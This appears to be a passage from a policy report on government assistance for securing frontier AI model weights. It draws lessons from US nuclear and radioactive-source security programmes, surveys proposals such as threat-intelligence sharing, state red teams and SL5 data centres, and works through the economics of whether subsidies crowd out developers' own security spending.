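NNSA also shared costs with industry on a system for tracking radioactive sources that travel by truck. In 2013 it spent about $800,000 on development, while companies that inspect welds and survey oil wells helped with designs and field tests. It expected the system to cost $300 to $500 for each weld-inspection device and $500 to $750 for each oil-survey truck. At those prices companies might have bought it themselves, and NNSA planned to hand it over to commercial manufacturers by summer 2015. But NNSA was still providing tracking devices in 2024,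 and in August 2025 Hirsch still listed commercial production as an objective. Government agencies also coordinated poorly. The Department of Homeland Security had already spent $271,000 on a study of tracking technology, but the NNSA officials responsible for source security learned of it only from GAO's auditors.

### Reactor operators pay for their own security

The United States took the opposite approach with commercial nuclear power. Under the eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, every operator must carry out security, training, emergency and cybersecurity plans approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the plant's own guards must be able to repel an attack of a severity set by the NRC, called the design basis threat.

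When the NRC tightened these requirements in 2009, it estimated that operators would pay $115.7 million at the start and $38.7 million a year afterwards, with a total present value of about $590 million. These figures cover only what the new rule added to existing requirements. The total is close to the $608 million that NNSA expected to spend on all the country's high-risk medical sites, although the two estimates use different methods.

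| Case | What the government provided | What the owner paid |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital upgrades | Design, equipment, installation and three to five years of upkeep, at about $318,000 a site before upkeep | About $10,000 a year after the warranty |
| Replacing caesium irradiators | Removal worth $500,000 and half the price of an X-ray machine | The other half |
| Tracking mobile sources | About $800,000 for development in 2013 | Help with design and testing; an expected $300 to $750 per device or truck, unless subsidised |
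| 2009 reactor security rule | Requirements and inspections | $115.7 million at the start and $38.7 million a year across the industry |

The government also tested the reactor operators' defences with mock attacks, in which a team tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the attackers had succeeded at 27, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. These results come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), a critical history by an expert at the Union of Concerned Scientists. The NRC raised its standards after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2005 Congress required it to run these exercises at every plant once every three years. Lyman says that performance then improved significantly and that about 5 to 10 percent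 of plants now fail each year.

Nearly half of operators failed in the 1990s, even though they already had to meet federal requirements, so tougher standards and regular testing probably explain much of the improvement. The NRC could report how often an attack would have worked. NNSA had no comparable measure of success for the hospital programme, though it could report how many alarms it had installed.

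Making operators pay gives them a reason to fight the requirements, and Lyman describes decades of industry pressure to weaken them. In April 2026 the NRC decided that by 2028 it would stop running the mock attacks and instead observe exercises run by the operators. Lyman objects to this decision, to cuts in routine inspections, and to a proposed rule that would weaken security requirements further. He has campaigned on the subject since before 2001 and is not a neutral source, but letting operators run the exercises does give them more control over how hard the tests are.

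Other industries show that voluntary standards have limits and that compulsory ones may not last. Mitch and colleagues describe an electricity industry body that promoted voluntary standards for years, though some companies did not fully follow them. The body asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005. The federal programme that required security measures at high-risk chemical plants lost its legal authority in 2023. The RAND team could not say which kind of regime produces the best security, because too little information about companies' performance is public.

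Under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a company seeking a reactor licence does not have to design the plant to withstand attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The company must protect the plant against the attackers the NRC specifies, while the government remains responsible for defending the country against other states.

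### What carries over to AI developers

Frontier developers differ from hospitals in number, expertise and the threats they face. The United States has about 1,500 high-risk medical sites and only a handful of frontier developers. The leading developers employ security specialists, whereas the hospitals often had nobody who understood security. Medical caesium is most likely to be stolen by insiders or lone extremists, but a developer also has to worry about foreign intelligence services. NNSA originally paid because the sites lacked both expertise and resources, and that reason does not justify buying ordinary cameras and locks for an AI company. It applies better to SL4 and SL5 protections, for which even a rich company may lack the expertise.

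The reactor rules suggest a way to divide the cost. A developer could pay for its own protection against criminals and insiders (SL3), and the government could help with defences against other states (SL4 and SL5). But the government would then do much more of the everyday work than it does in nuclear power, because foreign states hack routinely, while an attack by one on an American reactor would be extraordinary, perhaps an act of war. A developer that could leave defence against foreign states entirely to the government would have little reason to protect itself from its most persistent attackers.

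Candour would matter at least as much as it did in the hospitals, because a developer is unlikely to show government specialists its worst weaknesses if a regulator, a court or a competitor might learn of them. NNSA's compromise of sharing only general lessons would be harder to copy, because a guide based on four or five AI companies, unlike one based on hundreds of hospitals, would probably let readers guess which company had which problem. The donor would need to agree beforehand on what it may pass on, and perhaps on how long the company has to fix a fault before the regulator hears about it.

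Refusals would also matter more for AI than they did for hospitals. NNSA could move on to the next hospital when one declined, but if one of five leading developers declined, the programme would miss a fifth of them, and a thief could concentrate on that company. A purely voluntary offer is therefore riskier for AI, unless the law also sets a minimum security standard that every developer must meet.

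A large developer could easily afford the $10,000 a year that deterred a hospital. The greater burdens of upkeep would be employing staff to keep up with new methods of attack and slowing down researchers, who could not freely access the weights. These burdens last as long as the protection does, and a competitor without the same restrictions avoids them. NNSA's unenforceable statement is a poor model here. A donor would do better to sign a binding contract, before it installs anything, that sets out who pays for upkeep and for how long.

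Removal, NNSA's most successful method, has no good equivalent for AI. An X-ray machine can replace a caesium source, but a developer cannot sell its best model without keeping the weights somewhere. The programme's work with manufacturers applies better to AI. According to Harrington, irradiator makers agreed to fit the delay kits at the factory so that new machines would arrive already protected. Chip makers and cloud companies could similarly build protection for weights into the hardware that developers rent, and every customer would get it without having to volunteer.

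The large irradiation plants that sterilise medical supplies and other products may be the closest match to the AI industry in NNSA's work. In 2014 the United States had just over 60 of them, most run by two companies, and they held more than 98 percent of the radioactivity in the country's civilian sources. These companies already had cameras, motion detectors and coded locks, but NNSA recommended stronger access controls, remote monitoring and alarmed covers for the pools that hold the cobalt. Because the plants were complex, NNSA did not offer them its standard package for hospitals. It began with a trial at one plant and planned to approach the companies about the others once it had a working system.

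## What a government can give an AI developer

A government can help an AI developer protect its weights in six main ways. It can share intelligence about attackers, vet staff, send hackers to test the defences, fund research on secure hardware and software, provide a secure data centre, or give the developer money. American agencies already share intelligence with some technology companies and test the defences of some contractors. A government data centre built to keep out the most capable states is still a proposal.

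Nearly all of this help lets the government learn about the company, and some of it also gives the government control. Few of these arrangements exist yet for frontier developers, so the last column of the table shows the most likely outcome.

| Form of help | What enters the company | What the state learns | Who would own or control the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Briefings, warnings, technical signs of an attack | What attackers tried, if the company reports back | The agency decides who may read secret material |
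| Staff vetting | A clearance, a list of concerns, or a pass or fail | Who holds the sensitive jobs, and their backgrounds | The state keeps the files; the company decides whom to employ |
| Attack testing | State hackers, then a report on the flaws they found | The layout of the network and its worst weaknesses | Both sides hold the findings |
| Shared research | Designs, tools and tested components | Which hardware and software the company depends on | Whoever the funding contract names |
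| Secure data centre | Nothing; the weights move out | At least how much computing the model uses, and when | The state owns the building; the company keeps its rights in the model |
| Cash | Money | What the grant's terms require | The company owns what it buys |

### Threat intelligence

Sharing intelligence costs a government little, and Mitch and colleagues sort it by how soon a company can use it. Executives can use strategic intelligence to learn whether a foreign state is targeting their models and how hard it is trying. Operational intelligence describes a particular group's methods. Tactical intelligence covers details that a security team can search for immediately, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses. An industry specialist told the RAND team that the government shared too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that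 could guide executives' decisions.

Because much of the intelligence is secret, agencies must either clear some of the company's employees to read it or write a "tearline", a summary that leaves out how the agencies got the information. In a hypothetical exchange described by RAND, intelligence agencies write a tearline about a phishing campaign against AI developers, and one lead agency passes it to the developers' security teams. The teams search their systems for the signs described in the tearline and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names, returns the combined results to the intelligence agencies, and gives more detail to any company that found something.

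A government can brief a developer's employees more frankly if they have security clearances. But cleared employees need a specially secured room to read classified material, and they cannot share it with uncleared colleagues, who may include the engineer who has to fix the problem.

When government threat information fails to help, the usual reason is that nobody uses it. The RAND team's interviewees complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant and that too many agencies wanted to be the point of contact. In a 2019 survey of organisations that use threat intelligence, fewer than one in five named a government programme as their main source. Extra warnings can do harm if a security team has to read through them to find the one that matters.

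Developers also have legal worries about reporting their own weaknesses. A 2015 law protected companies that shared information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire in September 2025. Mitch and colleagues wanted Congress to update the law and explicitly include AI-specific flaws, so that developers could report them with more confidence.

### Vetting staff

Governments can check things about people that companies cannot. The most thorough check is the one for a security clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background investigations for the US government, would look into a researcher's past and then keep monitoring criminal, financial and terrorism databases for new problems. Only US citizens are eligible, and American AI research relies heavily on people born abroad.

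In a narrower investigation, the agency could look for ties to foreign intelligence services and leave the company to decide what to do about them. Mitch and colleagues think this might work for foreign nationals, but the agency would need new legal authority. Alternatively, the company could send in names and receive a pass or fail for each. American chemical plants once had to screen staff against the terrorist watchlist, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

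In return, the government gets a list of the people who can access a company's most valuable files, with details of their finances and foreign contacts, and that list would itself be worth stealing.

Passing a database check can also give false comfort, because the check may reveal a spy or a terrorist but is much less likely to reveal an employee who is careless or short of money. The databases also contain outdated records that can wrongly count against someone. Full clearances would be slow because the agency already had a substantial backlog in 2025, and AI researchers would add to it.

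### Attack testing by state agencies

A red team is a group of friendly hackers who attack an organisation to find its weaknesses. Many developers already employ or hire one. A government team can use secret intelligence to copy the methods of Chinese or Russian services, and it can test for longer. Commercial tests typically last two to three months, but CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, once spent eight months testing a single federal agency by posing as a state attacker trying to gain and keep access.

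The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, can test the security of defence contractors. CISA offers free security tests to public and private organisations. Both agencies could extend these tests to frontier developers, but skilled testers are scarce. Mitch and colleagues report that military red teams struggle to keep their staff and that CISA lost some of its testers to government cuts in early 2025.

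After a test, the company has a report that ranks its flaws by urgency, and the government's team knows where the weights are and which route to them worked. Developers may fear that a bad result will bring closer scrutiny, or that testers will see trade secrets and customers' data. RAND suggests starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the testers work openly alongside the company's defenders and show them each move. This builds trust and teaches the defenders a good deal, but it is a poor test of whether they would notice a real attack, because they know the exercise is under way.

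A harder problem arises if the government's hackers get in through a flaw that nobody else knows about. If they tell the company, it will fix the flaw and probably alert the software's maker, and the agency will lose a tool it could have used abroad. If they don't, the company remains exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The two sides would need to agree before the test begins on whether the agency will disclose such flaws.

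### A five-part programme to reach SL5

Intelligence, vetting and testing help a company defend the systems it already has, but SL5 also requires hardware and buildings that did not exist in 2025. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of AI theft, proposed that the US government develop them. Nevo wrote that the country would be years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if American security depended on it tomorrow. The White House would coordinate the programme over two to three years, with bodies including DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

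| Part | What the government would do | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that developers rely on, rewrite insecure parts, and develop mathematical proofs that critical programs behave as intended | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Release anti-tampering technology, fund secure components, trace the supply chain from factory to data centre | DARPA, National Science Foundation, Commerce Department |
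| Personnel | Design staff screening, advise on access controls, help employees who receive threats | CISA, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, CAISI |
| Facilities | Study, pilot and then build data centres that meet SL5 | Defense and Energy Departments, CAISI |
| Support across all of these | Attack important AI systems every quarter, and collect intelligence on threats to them | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

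The quarterly attacks would go well beyond the tests agencies now offer. The teams would use previously unknown software flaws, break into buildings, deceive staff and test what a rogue employee could do with a valid login. Nevo also wants the government to require developers to fix critical faults quickly, which would turn a free service into a form of regulation.

He describes the aim as optionality. The government would develop the tools now, and companies or agencies would deploy them only if models became important enough to justify the cost and inconvenience. Delaying deployment answers the objection that SL5 would slow down American developers. But the tools provide no protection until they are installed, and a company that has built its systems without them might need months or years to add them. This approach is most useful if someone can predict when a dangerous model will arrive.

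### Research on secure hardware and software

The research would fill gaps that a company cannot easily fill alone. Leading developers can have billions of lines of code, too much to check by hand. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security guidance. Several measures, such as monitoring every interaction with the weights, had no detailed standard for a company to follow or an auditor to check against.

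Confidential computing is one of the most promising technologies. A chip keeps data in an isolated area that even the machine's operator cannot read, which would help a developer whose weights are stored in another company's data centre. The newest AI chips support it, but as of 2025 no one had used it at the scale of frontier training. The largest data centres will soon hold millions of chips.

A government can also provide a limit on how fast data can leave the building. A model's answers are small, while its weights take up terabytes. At one megabit per second, copying one terabyte out would take about three months, which gives the defenders time to notice. A limit built into the hardware is harder for an intruder to switch off than one in software.

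A publicly funded device may work in a laboratory but never reach the market, so Nevo wants the programme to carry each technology at least as far as a test in realistic conditions. Official standards take a long time to write, and a hurried one may lock in a method that soon proves inferior. Agencies have kept some anti-tampering technology to themselves because it is sensitive. Releasing it would help American developers, but foreign engineers could then buy commercial chips containing it and study how it works.

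### A data centre owned by the government

The buildings are the most expensive part of Nevo's proposal. Officials would first study whether they could convert existing government or commercial sites. The Defense or Energy Department would then set up small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train large ones. If the pilots worked, the government would build full-scale SL5 data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

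The government would own the full-scale sites and run them in partnership with companies, much as it runs the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only vetted people who needed access for their work could enter. The pilot sites would test equipment and run sensitive models for government users. They would also provide emergency protection for a model whose importance became clear only after training.

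Moving a copy of the weights to a secure government site helps only if every other copy is equally safe. If a pilot site cannot train models, the weights it receives would already have been in an ordinary data centre for months, where a thief may have copied them. Commercial models also have to run in many places to serve their customers, and one or two government sites could not handle that traffic. The pilots would therefore best suit internal models, such as Anthropic's "Model 2".

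A company that housed its model in a government facility would also depend on the government to keep it running. By controlling the building and its electricity, the government could shut the model down even if confidential computing prevented it from reading the weights. A contract could limit when the government may do this, but the developer would have little recourse in an emergency. Gathering several companies' best models in one place would also make the site a better target for sabotage.

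### Cash

Cash is the least intrusive form of help, but it helps least at the highest levels of security. A grant could pay for guards and extra engineers, and the developer would have to tell the government only what the terms required. But the leading developers can already afford these staff and might have hired them anyway. A grant also cannot buy secret information about foreign hackers that an agency will not share, or a chip that nobody makes.

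That may be why neither Nevo nor RAND proposes simply paying a developer's security bills. Arnold's proposal for co-investment comes closest. Nevo would send some of the hardware money through federal research grants for small businesses, so that money would go to suppliers rather than developers.

Governments can also pay for security through procurement. Mitch and colleagues outline a scheme in which federal agencies would buy AI only from developers whose security matched the data involved. Developers would need something between SL1 and SL3 to handle ordinary personnel records, SL4 for law-enforcement data, and SL5 for Top Secret material. A company that wanted the most sensitive contracts could recover its security costs through them, but one with no interest in government work could ignore the scheme, however dangerous its models were.

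### Smaller proposals

RAND's voluntary option combines common standards, better intelligence-sharing, government red teams and staff vetting. RAND rates it low for both security and likely compliance, below three alternatives with enforceable rules, because it would improve security only in some areas, and only at companies that chose to take part. But it puts the least burden on industry. Agencies could also begin much of it quickly because it needs no major building programme, although some kinds of vetting would need new legal powers.

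Anthropic has urged the government to speed up security clearances and open both classified and unclassified communication channels. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the government's intelligence and long experience of cybersecurity would help companies secure their systems.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece published before the July 2025 AI Action Plan, proposes that the president declare AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector and give one agency permanent responsibility for helping it. The arrangement would follow the example of the Energy Department's programme for sharing cyber-risk information with electricity companies. A single agency would address the complaint about too many contacts, but it would need the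 NSA's cooperation because the NSA would still have the best intelligence.

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *After Mythos*, a plan by Rosen and Covino that falls between RAND's and Nevo's. Anthropic had recently judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. *After Mythos* recommends that the White House speed up technical standards for high-security data centres and launch a small pilot site for running models securely. It does not call for full-scale construction. The pilot would first establish whether the strongest measures work and what they cost, which seems the right order when the only cost estimate is "tens of billions".

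One proposal is for the NSA to help frontier developers, and the data centres that hold their weights, detect and analyse attacks. Participation would be voluntary. The agency's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, already does similar work for defence contractors, so this would extend an existing service.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If that is right, the government could not simply accept a company's refusal of help, the way it did when hospitals turned NNSA away.

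### What exists and what is still a proposal

The main American policy is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it does not set up a programme to guard developers' model weights. It mostly instructs agencies to strengthen federal networks, help hospitals, banks and utilities get better cyber defences, and set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws. It also gave the White House budget office 30 days to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding such flaws. AI developers will benefit from the clearinghouse like anyone else who runs the same software.

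The order sets up government access to developers' models. The NSA's director uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision during a model's development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

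The government must protect the company's secrets during this access, but the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer whose weights leaked from a government system would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to security assistance. Mitch and colleagues note that it called for an information-sharing centre for AI, better exchange of threat information between government and developers, and higher priority for intelligence on AI risks. Such a plan directs the administration's own agencies but does not oblige companies to take part or Congress to provide money.

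| Help or access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access to covered models before release | Policy under the June 2026 order; voluntary, with an unpublished framework |
| NSA threat intelligence and testing for defence contractors | Existing service |
| CISA attack tests for private organisations | Existing service, with fewer testers after the 2025 cuts |
| Information-sharing centre for AI | Policy in the 2025 Action Plan |
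| NSA threat detection for frontier developers generally | Proposed by Rosen and Covino |
| Government vetting of developers' staff | Proposed by Mitch and colleagues, and by Nevo |
| Secure pilot site | Proposed by Nevo, and by Rosen and Covino |
| Full-scale SL5 data centres | Proposed by Nevo |
| Public co-investment in developers' security | Proposed by Arnold |

Rosen and Covino also want CAISI to share more information, exchange staff and run joint tests with Britain's AI Security Institute, but these steps would not make the weights harder to steal.

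### Why help brings access

To protect model weights, an agency needs some access. It has to know where the weights are, and it has to know whose models are the most dangerous before it can decide which company to help first. This is difficult in the United States because the agency best able to help also wants the models for itself and has begun to influence their release.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that his agency wanted access to "all the models". He linked this to the new testing programme and to the agency's wish to acquire better AI quickly (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). The NSA might use a model on the company's servers, run it in a government-controlled environment, or use it to test the security of classified networks. Using it on the company's servers would show the NSA what the model can do without giving it the weights. Running it in a government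 environment could mean giving the government its own copy, which thieves could also target. Kosiba did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*) or say whether the NSA had access to any unreleased model.

Officials finished the framework for the testing programme by its 1 August deadline but kept it secret. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

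In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) revealed that the oversight went further than the public had known. It reports that the NSA closely examines unreleased models and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or explain how the government stopped them, so it is unclear whether officials gave orders or companies took strong advice.

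A developer that depends on the government for intelligence, clearances and contracts has good reason to accept its advice, even when doing so is voluntary. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing while they worked with the White House on secret safety measures. The law firm Ropes & Gray had earlier called Trump's order voluntary in form, but pointed to the substantial machinery it created (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

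The case for government access begins with internal models, which a developer may never release. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could know more about these models than American officials, who would then learn what a model could do only after it was stolen. Rosen and Covino add that existing testing agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release, so the strongest models may go unreviewed.

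A recent dispute over encryption shows what access can achieve. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. The NSA also brought forward a public warning and told organisations how to upgrade their encryption, which all three companies welcomed. VandeHei considers the episode an example of good governance, and without the private reports the agency would have had less time to prepare.

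This case is weaker evidence that government access protects weights. The officials learned what the models could do and tried to limit the work. Limiting the work reduces what a thief could take, but it doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

The strongest argument against the present arrangement is that the NSA has too many roles. It tests a developer's models and may also delay the next one, so the developer has the same reason to hide serious flaws as hospital managers had to hide problems from their inspectors. The NSA also collects software flaws and foreign secrets, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

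Secrecy makes these conflicts hard to check. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, points out that classification lets officials widen or narrow their review without telling anyone. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who receive a model early. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, so companies that miss out may suspect favouritism.

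Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign states. If it does, Britain might need US government permission even to test the model whose weights it was offering to help protect. Such an offer is hypothetical for now, but a secret rule would make it difficult even to plan one.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing the tests of hacking ability could show attackers which skills the government worries about and could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Those reasons do not apply to the procedure, so the administration could keep the tests secret but publish who makes the decision, how long it may take, what happens to the company's information and how a company can appeal.

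A government could also separate security help from oversight, as NNSA's policy did for the hospitals. One team would look for weaknesses in a developer's defences and could not pass its findings to the officials who review models unless a theft was under way or the company had refused to repair a serious fault.

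## Does public money add security or replace company spending?

Public money makes a company's weights safer only if the company does not cut its own security budget by the same amount. If a government pays $50 million for guards and engineers that a developer was about to hire anyway, the weights are no safer than they would have been without the aid, and the developer has $50 million more to spend on computing or anything else. Economists call this crowding out. A government has reason to pay only for additional security, meaning protection that would not exist without the aid.

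### Why a company may spend too little

The economic case for aid starts from the claim that developers, left alone, buy too little security. A developer whose weights are stolen may lose sales and its lead. But if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear that harm, which economists call an externality. Nevo describes an extreme example involving sabotage rather than theft, in which a hostile state plants a hidden flaw in an AI system and leaves it unused until a war, so the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

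*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a University of Maryland study for the US Department of Homeland Security, drew on interviews with executives who decide on security budgets. They gave little or no thought to harm outside the company. Security also competes badly for money inside the company, because the finance department can count the revenue from a new product but nobody sees the breaches that good security prevents. At the four hacked companies in the study, including the retailer Target and the bank JPMorgan Chase, security spending rose sharply after a major breach. Waiting for a breach is a poor plan for an AI developer because it cannot recover stolen weights.

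Competition also limits what companies will spend on security. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish made a rough guess in 2024 that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much while its rivals did not would fall behind. He thought commercial incentives might get developers to SL3, and a few to SL4, but no further. The reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic are so far consistent with that prediction.

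Some economists doubt that the shortfall is large. *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, which studies American financial firms, argues that companies would not spend so much on security unless it gave them a good return. The same is surely true of AI developers, whose weights are among their most valuable property. But this shows only that they have a reason to buy some security, and they could still buy much less than would be best for everyone.

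Security can also divert a thief to another company. If five developers have models of similar strength and one improves its defences, a thief may steal from one of the others instead. The first company benefits, but the public is about as exposed as before. A company could even spend more on security than is best for the public, because much of that spending only moves the theft elsewhere.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

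*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the usual starting point for calculating how much security a company should buy. In its model, L is the company's potential loss and v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. Spending an amount z lowers that probability to S, which reduces the expected loss by (v − S) × L. The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

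Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces risk less than the one before, so the company stops spending while some risk remains. For two families of formulas relating spending to the probability of a breach, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss without extra spending. In the simplest version of the first family, the limit is 25 percent.

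In the second family, a company whose information is extremely vulnerable does best to spend nothing, because each dollar barely reduces the risk. In one numerical case with a potential loss of $400,000, investment pays only if the initial chance of a successful attack is between about 10 and 70 percent. A developer facing the best state hackers could be in a similar position. If any improvement it can afford would hardly slow them down, it may sensibly stop at SL3 and accept the risk, and a small subsidy would not change that decision.

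The Gordon-Loeb model assumes that a company decides once, faces a single threat that its defences do not alter, and treats a certain loss of $50 million as no worse than an even chance of losing $100 million. It also assumes that the company can buy security in small amounts with no large upfront cost, but a fully isolated network for the weights is a large purchase, and half of one may protect nothing. Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, and the theft of a frontier model might involve both. The model is therefore more useful for predicting what a company will spend on security than for deciding how much a country should want.

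Critics have questioned the 37 percent figure too. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that meets all the original conditions and in which the best spending approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it approached 100 percent. He also saw no reason to think that either family of formulas describes a real defence, and noted that the model ignores how security raises the attacker's costs. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) extended the model over time, with equipment that gradually loses its value. It found that, on balance, security costs its user less than the one-period version implies, which would justify buying somewhat more.

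The basic logic of crowding out still holds despite these criticisms, because it assumes only that a company weighs its own costs against its own losses. But the criticisms do make the model unsuitable for setting the size of a real grant.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer would lose $5 billion if someone stole its weights, and the theft would cost everyone else another $45 billion. If the developer spends z million dollars on security, the probability of theft is

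0.2 / (0.01z + 1)

With no spending the probability is 20 percent, and the developer's expected loss is $1 billion. With spending, its total expected cost in millions of dollars is

z + 5,000 × 0.2 / (0.01z + 1)

The developer's security spending plus its expected loss from theft is lowest when (0.01z + 1)² = 10, so the developer spends about $216 million and the probability of theft falls to 6.3 percent. It stops there because another $1 million of spending would reduce its own expected loss by only about $1 million. But that $1 million would reduce the combined expected loss of the developer and everyone else by about $10 million. Counting the full $50 billion of harm, the best level of spending is $900 million, where (0.01z + 1)² = 100 and the probability of theft is 2 percent.

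Suppose a government gives the developer $200 million that can be spent only on security. The developer still gains a little by spending more, so it adds $16 million of its own, and the total stays at $216 million. The gift has replaced $200 million that the developer would have spent itself. A $400 million gift exceeds $216 million, so the developer spends nothing of its own and the total rises by $184 million. Reaching $900 million would take a $900 million gift.

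The government could instead pay a share of every security bill, which makes each extra dollar of security cheaper for the developer. If the government pays half, the developer raises total spending from $216 million to $347 million. For the developer to choose a total of $900 million, the government must pay 90 percent, or $810 million. Total spending then more than quadruples, but the developer's own spending falls from $216 million to $90 million.

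| Arrangement | Government pays ($m) | Developer pays ($m) | Added to the total ($m) | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0 | 216 | 0 | 6.3% |
| $200 million gift | 200 | 16 | 0 | 6.3% |
| $400 million gift | 400 | 0 | 184 | 4.0% |
| Half of all costs | 174 | 174 | 131 | 4.5% |
| 90 percent of all costs | 810 | 90 | 684 | 2.0% |
| Everything from $216 million to $900 million | 684 | 216 | 684 | 2.0% |
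| A law requiring $900 million | 0 | 900 | 684 | 2.0% |

If the government pays only for spending above the old baseline of $216 million, it can raise total security spending to $900 million for about $684 million. A tough negotiator might pay only $468 million, because the extra protection reduces the developer's own expected loss by $216 million, and the developer should be willing to contribute up to that much. Even the most expensive of these arrangements is worth having if the harm to others is anywhere near $45 billion, because raising spending from $216 million to $900 million reduces the total expected harm from about $3.2 billion to $1 billion.

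### Why the baseline is hard to verify

The cheapest arrangements depend on the government knowing what the developer would have spent without aid. The developer has a spending plan, but the government sees only what the developer chooses to show it. If the developer persuades officials that it would have spent $100 million when the true figure is $216 million, the government will pay $800 million to reach the target, and $116 million of that will replace money the developer would have spent anyway.

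Last year's accounts are only a partial check on whether public money has replaced a developer's own security spending. An engineer may spend the morning speeding up a training run and the afternoon restricting access to the weights, and the developer can decide which budget to charge for the salary. Gordon and colleagues wanted the US financial regulator to suggest that companies publish what they spend on security. Publishing these figures would help, though companies could still choose what to count.

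An accurate baseline also goes out of date. If the developer's next model is worth twice as much to it, so that theft would cost it $10 billion, it will spend $347 million on security without government help. A government still paying for everything above the old baseline of $216 million would then cover $131 million that the developer would have spent anyway. A breach at a competitor could have the same effect, because frightened companies spend more on security.

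The government could make the grant conditional on the developer keeping up its own security spending, but a fixed minimum would soon be out of date at a company growing this fast. Paying for specific items that no developer buys, such as a prototype of an SL5 component, is less likely to replace the company's own spending. The government then has to judge only whether the developer would have bought that item, which is easier than judging what its whole security budget would have been without the grant.

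### What companies do when governments help

There is little direct evidence on how companies respond to security subsidies. Gordon and colleagues surveyed senior executives about which kinds of government help would lead their firms to spend more. The executives rated cost sharing, direct grants and tax incentives highest. They said technical assistance, information sharing, faster security clearances and priority for government contracts would have little effect.

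The answer about cost sharing fits the model, since people buy more of something when someone else pays part of the price. The answer about grants fits less well, because a plain grant smaller than the baseline should change nothing. But these executives were predicting their own behaviour, and anyone who might receive a grant has a reason to say grants work. The study did not measure what firms did after receiving a grant.

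The hospital programme gives some indirect evidence that aid can add security, since a hospital that turned down a free system because of its upkeep would hardly have bought one itself. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that the hospital had little of its own to lose from a dirty bomb. In the worked example, a company that stood to lose less than $500 million would spend nothing without aid, so every dollar of aid would add to total security spending. Frontier developers have far more to lose from theft than hospitals did from a dirty bomb, so they already spend more on security, which leaves more spending for aid to replace.

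The plutonium store at Mayak is harder to interpret. Russia was short of money when its share of the cost shrank, but it also had less reason to pay once the United States seemed likely to finish the building. Payment records are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and a government funding security at an AI company would have the same difficulty.

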